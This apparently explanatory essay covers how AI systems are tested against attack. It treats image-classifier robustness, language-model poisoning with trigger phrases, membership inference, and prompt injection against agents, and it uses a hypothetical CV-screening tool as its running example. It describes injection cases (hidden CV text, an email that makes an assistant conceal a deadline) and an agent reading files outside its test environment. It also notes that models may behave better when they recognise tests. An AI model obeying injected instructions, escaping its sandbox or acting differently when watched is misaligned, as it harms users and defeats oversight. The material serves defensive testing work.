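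*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives an example of how much results can differ between attacks. A face recognition network with a privacy defence was still right on 88.8% of images under the query attack, but on 16.9% under one gradient attack and 0.9% under each of the other two. The network got every image wrong under at least one of the four attacks. A tester who used only the query attack would have thought the network very robust.

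RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Its best-known task is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with the limit of 8/255. These were some of its entries in April 2026:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without a defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
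| Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked first | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top model, from 2024, still fails on about a quarter of the images. CIFAR-10 is also an easy task by present standards. On a version with 100 categories, the leading model in the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

The leader's clean accuracy looks better than it is when compared with the ordinary model in the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with the best undefended ones, which had reached 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points more than the leader.

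The ranking also shows why testers still need adaptive attacks. AutoAttack gave the second-ranked model a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an adapted attack lowered this to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used an attack carried over from the model it was based on. A search for attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower the figure and only a proof can show that no better attack exists.

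### Proof instead of search

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that no allowed change to the input can alter the model's answer. Suppose a model computes 3*a* − 2*b* and accepts an applicant if the result is above 0.5. An attacker can set *a* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible result is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model accepts the applicant whichever of these values the attacker chooses. For a neural network, a verifier can work out the range of possible values layer by layer, up to the answer.

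The ranges are often wider than necessary because the verifier treats related quantities as if they could vary separately. For example, *a* − *a* is always 0, but subtracting the range of *a* from itself gives −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the verifier may be unable to prove that a model is safe even though no attack exists. Dividing the problem into many cases can give a more exact answer, but this can take far too long for a large network.

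Developers can instead train a network to be easier to verify. RobustBench includes one from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 points. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so it gets more than half of the unaltered pictures wrong.

Randomised smoothing also works on larger networks. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with different random noise and takes the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter this answer. The radius is

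*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *pB* is the probability of the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

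The formula gives the smallest change that could let the runner-up tie with the top class. A change of size *r* shifts the noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers Φ⁻¹(*pA*) by *r*/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*pB*) by the same amount. These values become equal when 2*r*/σ = Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*), and solving for *r* gives the radius.

For σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel value by just under 0.64, or all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.2% each, without affecting the answer. The RobustBench limit of 3% per value allows a total change of up to 1.74, so this certificate would not cover every change within that limit.

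Testers have to estimate *pA* and *pB* from a sample of noisy copies. Even if 1,000 copies all gave the same answer, the testers could claim only that *pA* is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.23. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, so a provider who certifies the system and then classifies each image once, to save money, has no guarantee.

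Both kinds of proof show only that an answer will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a wrong answer can also have a certificate. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, which breaks certified defences by making changes that are larger than the radius but still look natural. The model can then give a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The software that produces the proofs can also be faulty. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers.

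For the recruitment tool, a certificate for the model would not cover the software that extracts text from CVs or white text on a white page. It also would not show whether someone had tampered with the training data.

### Planting poison on purpose

Testers can measure how well a system resists data poisoning by poisoning a copy of it. For the recruitment tool, they could copy the training data and add invented hiring decisions in which every applicant whose CV contains a certain phrase got the job. After retraining the model on this data, they would submit the same CVs with and without the phrase and count how many more reached the shortlist with it. They would also need to repeat the test on a model trained without the invented decisions, because the phrase might raise scores anyway.

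Testers should vary the number of poisoned examples, because the danger depends on how few an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. A provider who assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data would seriously underestimate the risk to a large model.

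Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need more documents to teach a model something subtler. The test only measures how well the system resists the kind of poisoning that the testers thought of, and it can't show whether the real training data already contains poison.

### Testing whether training data leaks

In membership inference, an outsider works out whose records a model learned from, as in the attack on the clinic's patient records. If the provider of the recruitment tool trains its model on old job applications, a company could use the same attack to find out whether one of its employees has been applying elsewhere. To test for this, the provider trains the model on half of a set of CVs and counts how often an attack correctly identifies which half a CV came from.

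Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Take two attacks on 2,000 CVs, half of which the provider used in training (all figures invented):

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training CVs correctly flagged | 510 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Other CVs wrongly flagged | 490 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 51% |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 95% |

The first attack is hardly better than tossing a coin, but the second exposes 20 people almost with certainty. Testers should therefore fix a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and report the share of training records that the attack finds at that rate. For the second attack, that share is 2%. Carlini and colleagues argued for this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). In their own attack, they trained many comparison models, some with a given record and some without it,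 and checked which group the target model resembled more. At low false-alarm rates, this attack was about ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied strong attacks of this kind to language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacks worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions (guessing gives 0.5). This is fairly reassuring about the typical training record, but AUC is also an average, so a provider with sensitive records would still want the result at a low false-alarm rate.

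Making a model more resistant to one attack may make it less resistant to another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes the privacy of training data to features that an attacker can easily manipulate. If that is right, making a model harder to fool may also make its training data easier to extract, and the provider should repeat the confidentiality tests after each such change.

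### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

An applicant can cheat by typing a few words in white, which takes a minute and no mathematics. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point to plenty of evidence that actual attackers use such simple tactics. The phishing pages that used cropped and blurred images to get past a commercial detector fit this pattern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors take a lot of resources and achieve little, because outsiders normally can't see a detector's gradients or send it queries.

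Tests on physical objects partly support the objection. Researchers had shown how to hide traffic signs from academic models or make those models detect signs that weren't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some such attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but that overall they succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so someone who wants to hide the sign has to fool the system during the car's whole approach, not just in one picture.

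In the Gmail case, however, using gradients may well have been the attacker's easiest option, though Nasr and colleagues agree that it rarely is. Malware that can fool a specialised scanner takes a lot of work to write, and the standard attack on Magika avoided that work by sending the file to the wrong scanner. Small changes can also be necessary when people will see the input, because the attack may fail if they notice anything odd. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, so that the chatbot Grok identified it as an edible species and said it was safe to eat. Researchers carried out both attacks as demonstrations, so they are evidence that such attacks are practical, but not that criminals use them.

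Some researchers also reply that these tests measure how fragile a model is in general. Nasr and colleagues, for example, accept that a malware author has no particular reason to change only a few bytes, but they take it as a sign of inherent weakness that so few are enough. This argument is convincing when a model does badly. If changes that people can barely see reduce its accuracy from 95% to 0%, it clearly doesn't recognise objects the way people do, and other changes will probably confuse it too. The argument is much less convincing when a model does well, because resistance to small pixel changes doesn't guarantee resistance to anything else, as the gap Talluri measured shows.

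Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to take account of the resources an attack requires. For the recruitment tool, that means testing white text first, because it takes little effort. But a difficult attack can quickly become easy. Developing a gradient-based attack takes an expert, but if the expert turns it into a free website that rewrites CVs, every other applicant can use it without that expertise.

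It is also sensible to judge an imperfect defence by how much effort an attacker needs to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues helped Google deploy a better-defended version of Magika in Gmail. Even a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The model is still vulnerable, but they aimed only to make it strong enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

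## How are language-model applications and agents tested against attack?

Testers of an image classifier limit how much an attacker may change each pixel, then search for the worst change within that limit. Testers of a language model have no natural limit to set and no equally reliable way to search for the worst attack.

### What is different about language models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a proper fix, because language models don't separate instructions from data, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The centre contrasted it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar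 Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, are slightly more hopeful. They mention attempts to separate instructions from data in language models, but consider the separation fragile and hard to check in systems that work in many steps. Testers therefore have to attack the system and see what happens, rather than only inspect how it separates the two.

Text also has no equivalent of the 3% pixel limit, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while an applicant can rewrite a whole CV without misstating anything. Testers usually let the attacker write anything, but only in one place, such as the body of an email.

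Searching for attacks is also harder, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable. (Nasr was also the first author of the Gmail study.) A program that needs little computation can find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person could, but the paper notes that experts working by trial and error have routinely done better than programs at attacking language models.

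Finally, because an agent can act through tools, testers need to check its actions as well as its output. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so testers who read only the summary would miss the attack.

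### Attacks by the user and by a third party

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for example to get instructions for building a weapon. Testers need a list of forbidden requests to try. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. To test for this, they need an innocent task, a place where an outsider could put text, and an action that the user wouldn't want.

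Recruiters are the users of the recruitment tool, so an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a third party. A recruiter who gets the tool to rank applicants by age, against the provider's rules, would be jailbreaking it.

An agent's resistance to direct attacks by users is weak evidence that it will resist indirect attacks, which third parties place in material the agent processes. OpenAI attacked its model GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attempts succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In an earlier contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded.

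Users can also keep talking after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests of 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7% of single messages but 24.7% of conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the single-message rate was higher, at 64.9% compared with 30.9% for conversations, so testers can't infer one rate from the other. A single-message test is about right for an applicant who sends in one CV, but it would no longer be enough if the employer added a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

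### Fixed sets of attacks

The simplest test uses prewritten attacks. AgentDojo, the most popular set of such tests for agents, simulates everyday tasks and places a prompt injection in the data that one of the agent's tools returns. Testers count the scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks is quick, cheap and easy to repeat, which makes it useful after every update. But a low success rate may only mean that the developers have dealt with those particular attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks no longer worked on the leading models by mid-2025.

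Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence used markers to set trusted text apart, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of scenarios, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded in more than 95%. For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks' success rate was above 90%.

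### Attackers that adapt

An automated adaptive attacker repeatedly writes a batch of candidate texts, tries them on the system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In some versions, a language model does the rewriting. In others, the attacker is itself a model that learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method seemed most likely to work on each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand, because automatic graders are also models and an attack can fool them.

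The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The study is better evidence about testing, because several kinds of defence looked strong in one kind of test and useless in another.

An automated attack program can also keep finding the same kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment that ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful new attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection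 in 19 of 40 tasks, but the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in only 11.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because many of the attacks reworded a few techniques. The test covered only forty tasks, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. Testers should still report how many different techniques worked, because 7,132 successful attacks could exploit thousands of different weaknesses or only a handful.

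Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a much stronger attacker out of 16 cooperating AI agents and tested it on 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the assistant record blood pressure and heart rate readings. The attacker can write only in the booking tool's confirmation message. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant uses the tool the attacker intended and gets practically every detail right.

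The agents worked in eight pairs, and each agent could test 20 texts, so the total budget was 320 attempts per scenario. They could see one another's best results and leave notes on a shared board. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, some of the results were:

| Model under attack | Scenarios withstood, 150 attempts | Scenarios withstood, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
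| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the protections Google puts around them, so those results are for the models alone. Even the best model failed in 34 of 100 scenarios. Its failures rose from 13 to 34 when the number of attempts allowed roughly doubled to 320, which gives no reason to think that they would have stopped rising there.

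The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Weaker attacking models succeeded in at most about 3% of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, and several succeeded in none, so a developer who had tested only with them would have thought the model almost immune.

### Public contests

Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't all attack the same one. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

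In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and gave an acceptable answer in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The 16% is more relevant to someone who mainly worries about the action, for example because it can't be undone.

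People find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people were competing with one program, but a provider can still learn from it that the program missed some attacks.

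A single attack can also work against many targets. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant's attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So a provider will learn little about a strong model by collecting attacks that work on a weak one.

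Contest participants had some unrealistic advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems right given how much the attackers knew, but more skilled or patient attackers could get a higher success rate.

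### Why recent contest figures are so much lower

Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models were failing on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, across 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, the attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. These results seem at first to conflict with Gemini 4 Argon failing in 34% of scenarios.

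The age of the contest attacks explains much of this. People wrote them to beat earlier models, and the organisers passed successful ones on to the companies that make the models, so later models may well have been trained on them. The agents in the Google DeepMind study wrote new attacks for the model they were attacking. Kurakin and colleagues describe human red teaming in the contest as close to saturation, but their evidence comes mostly from replayed attacks, so a new contest against the latest models might go quite differently.

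The percentages also measure different things. The contest's main figure is the share of attempts that succeed, whereas Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts but failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Each scenario received about 324 attempts on average, close to the 320 allowed in the Google DeepMind study. The match between 35% and 34% is a coincidence, because the models and scenarios differed.

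The attackers' goals also differed. Contest participants had to make the agent do something harmful. A model may refuse because the action looks harmful, even if it would otherwise follow a stranger's instructions. Kurakin and colleagues chose random, mostly harmless actions to test whether the model would follow the instructions. Their test is more relevant to the recruitment tool, because giving an applicant a high score doesn't look harmful.

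An attack on a finished product may also have to get past the protections around the model. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with these protections switched on, using a different attacking model. Its attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. This rate was lower than in the main experiment, but the two tests differed in too many ways to tell how much of the drop was due to the protections.

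### Penetration tests of the whole system

A penetration tester attacks a company's computers with the company's permission and reports how far they got. Traditionally, the attack succeeds if the tester takes control of some resource, for example by copying a secret file or gaining administrator rights. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf argue that testers of AI systems need a broader definition of success, one that includes making the system violate its purpose even if every computer stays secure.

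One example is an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and they cause it to downgrade a serious alert that it should have passed to a human analyst. Although the assistant has failed at its task, a traditional test might record no break-in because nobody has stolen a password or altered a database.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose six steps. Testers write down what the system must achieve, work out which behaviour of the model affects that goal, and list the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour. They decide in advance what counts as failure, carry out the attacks, and report the evidence. For the recruitment tool, the goal could be that no applicant gains or loses a place on a shortlist for reasons unrelated to the job. A failure would be any change to a CV that lifts an applicant over the cut-off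 without changing their qualifications.

The report should include the threat model, the number of trials and successes, the model version and settings, and the harm that would follow. They distinguish five possible results, shown here with invented findings:

| Result | Finding in the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Hidden text repeatedly gets a weaker applicant onto the shortlist |
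| Conditional penetration | This works only if the employer has switched on a particular setting |
| Behavioural susceptibility | Hidden text raises the score by five points, but nobody crosses the cut-off |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The tool underrates two-column CVs, and no attacker is involved |
| No observed penetration | None of the attacks changed a shortlist |

Whether a test gives the first or the third result depends partly on which CVs the testers choose. Five extra points will shortlist an applicant who is three points below the cut-off, but not one who is 30 points below it. The testers should therefore include applicants who only just missed the shortlist.

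This proposal offers an argument and a worked example but no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that testers who use it find more problems. The change in definition still seems right for the recruitment tool, where the most likely attacker wants an interview rather than access to the server. A penetration test covers more of the system than the other tests, but its attacks aren't necessarily stronger. Testers can use fixed attacks, automated attackers or a team of people, and those who relied on fixed attacks would have the problem that Nasr and colleagues found.

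### What a sound test needs

Testers first define the threat model, because it determines what the attacker may do in the test. For prompt injection, it has to specify where the attacker can put text and what they can see.

The testers then have to decide how many attempts to allow, and report both that number and the setting, because the results depend on both. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

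Test results should also list the protections that were on. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%. The Space Lab reports that in a browser test of Claude Opus 5, 3.70% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. Developers need to test the model alone to see whether it has improved, but the provider of a finished product should mainly test what its customers will use. Anthropic took a similar approach in the prompt injection tests in *System Card* (September 2026), where an older model answered any request that a filter in Anthropic's products would have sent to it.

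The attackers in a test should know how the defence works. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. They beat it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of it, and 95% of the time once their attacker knew the design. Attackers can also learn from what a product displays. When one of the weaker attackers could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, the model withstood attack in 92% of scenarios instead of 100%.

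Testers also have to measure whether the system is still useful, because an agent that stops work whenever something looks suspicious will do very well in a security test. Help Net Security describes PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. In one test, it blocked slightly more attacks than a rival method, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' real tasks. Testers should report the task completion rate with and without attacks, since a filter may lower it only when there is something to remove.

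It is sensible to repeat each attack, because the same text may work once and then fail. A single success proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how reliable it is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work again, although at least 50% did on the Claude and GPT models.

These tests should run in an isolated environment, with invented data, dummy email accounts and no connection to real customers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. In a much milder case, which Anthropic rated low in severity, an external tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Testers should therefore assume that the agent may try to escape the test environment, and have someone watching who can stop it.

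Testing has to be repeated because both the models and the attacks change. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google also has specialised teams of people who simulate attacks on the AI features in its office software.

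### Testing the recruitment tool

The main attacker is an applicant, who sends in one CV and never sees the score. Testing with one attempt might be enough for this threat. The provider should also test with many more attempts, because someone could buy the tool, practise on it and sell rewritten CVs to hundreds of applicants.

Suppose the testers copy 50 past hiring rounds. In each, they pick an applicant who just missed the shortlist and was less qualified than the people on it. The attacker may reword that applicant's CV and add text that recruiters can't see, but must not change the visible facts. Visible lies, such as a false degree, are also a problem, but employers faced them before they used language models. The testers try a fixed set of known attacks, then give an automated attacker 150 attempts per round. They also submit 400 honest CVs from qualified applicants. All results in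 this example are invented.

| Version of the tool | Rounds in which a known attack works | Rounds in which the adaptive attacker succeeds | Qualified honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 400 |
| Discards invisible text | 1 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 400 |
| Also rejects suspicious CVs | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 52 of 400 |

The adaptive attacker beats the third version in a fifth of the rounds, presumably with visible wording that a recruiter would find normal. If the provider tested this version with only the known attacks, it would look perfect.

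The last column is at least as important. The third and strictest version rejects 13% of qualified honest applicants instead of 5%. With 4,000 qualified applicants a year, that means 320 more people turned away by mistake. Even under the earlier pessimistic assumption, cheats took 60 places a year, so this version would do more than five times as much harm as it could prevent.

The testers need two comparisons to interpret these numbers. They should submit the unchanged CVs several times, because an applicant this close to the cut-off may cross it by chance. They should also add harmless hidden text to some CVs. If this raises scores as often as the attacks do, the tool is reacting to extra text in general, which is a different fault for the provider to repair.

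Other attackers need separate tests. Testers playing recruiters could use both single messages and whole conversations to try to get the tool to rank applicants by age. A tester with a trial account could try to extract the scoring instructions.

The list would grow if the provider turned the tool into an agent that emails applicants and books interviews. Hidden text in an application might then get the applicant an invitation without changing their score, or make the agent send them other people's details. The testers would have to check every outgoing email and calendar entry as well as the shortlist.

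After each model update, the provider can quickly rerun the attacks that worked before. It should also give the adaptive attacker a full budget again to search for new attacks, because the new model may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

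## What does a passed test prove?

Suppose the provider changes the software to discard invisible text. Testers then submit 300 CVs with hidden instructions, and none reaches a shortlist. (All figures for the recruitment tool are again invented.) This result is encouraging, but the failure rate may still be above zero. If hidden text worked once in 500 attempts, the testers would have a better than even chance of seeing no failures in 300.

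### No failures in 300 trials

The testers can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* trials pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%, so the testers can claim only that, with 95% confidence, this kind of hidden text works less than 1% of the time.

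Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of operations. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

If the true failure rate is at the limit, a new sample of the same size will contain three failures on average, and more than three about a third of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who misread the rule as a forecast that a future sample will contain at most three failures.

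The limit can also be far too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old version caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in the first 167. The rule puts the new version's limit at 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, although nobody had any reason to think it was worse. Someone who started by expecting the two versions to be about equally risky would get a limit of 0.11%. A provider rarely has such a track record for a new kind of attack, so 3/*n* is a sensible default there.

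A cautious estimate at one step can make the next estimate too optimistic. The newborn daughter of one of these statisticians tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. If her parents had used the cautious false-alarm rate of 3/13,000, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With the best estimate of that rate, her chance was 5.3%.

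### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Let *p*₁ be the rate of harmful answers if the system's risk is elevated, and *p*₀ the rate if its risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in *n* independent trials is

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

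The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of acceptable risk.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₀ = 0.0005, a system with elevated risk would pass 59% of the time and one with acceptable risk 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. For someone who thought the two equally likely before the test, a pass would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, a pass would lower it to about 7%. A pass is weaker evidence when the harm is rare, because even a system with elevated risk usually passes.

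Kaur adds that when harm is frequent, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct, but it could mislead someone who assumes that every failure counts against a system. A system with elevated risk that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1% would give about five in 520 requests, so a single harmful answer is also evidence of acceptable risk, though weaker evidence than no harmful answers.

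### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

The same formula works for a skilled red team if *p*₁ and *p*₀ become the team's chances of breaking an unsafe and a safe system. These are Kaur's illustrative figures for a single campaign in which the team finds nothing:

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking a safe system | Likelihood ratio if the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
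| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three teams have the same high success rate against unsafe systems, but only the first team's failure is good evidence of safety. Testers would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence from harmful requests at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

A red team that counts any rise in an applicant's score as a success will "succeed" against nearly every recruitment tool, including good ones, because scores vary a little by chance. Another team might count a success only if an attack repeatedly puts a weaker applicant on the shortlist and resubmitting the unchanged CV doesn't. It will succeed less often, but its results will separate good tools from bad ones much better.

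To estimate *p*₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The provider already has one in the unprotected version of the tool. If the red team can't beat that version, its failure against the protected one is little evidence that the protection works. *p*₀ is harder to estimate, because testers would need a system they knew to be safe. The control can also give a misleading estimate if the model being tested recognises tests and behaves better during them.

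### Why attacks break the calculation

Both formulas assume independent trials, and test sets often violate this. For example, testers may write 12 hidden instructions and put each into 25 CVs, for a total of 300 trials. If the tool resists an instruction in one CV, it will probably resist it in the next. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 trials give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

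The trials also have to resemble what the system will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark requests were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Even if the testers' trials are independent and realistic, an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that below 5%, the provider would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.005%, and testers would need about 58,000 trials without a successful attack to show this. A company practising on the tool could make repeated attempts in a way that an applicant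 with one CV can't.

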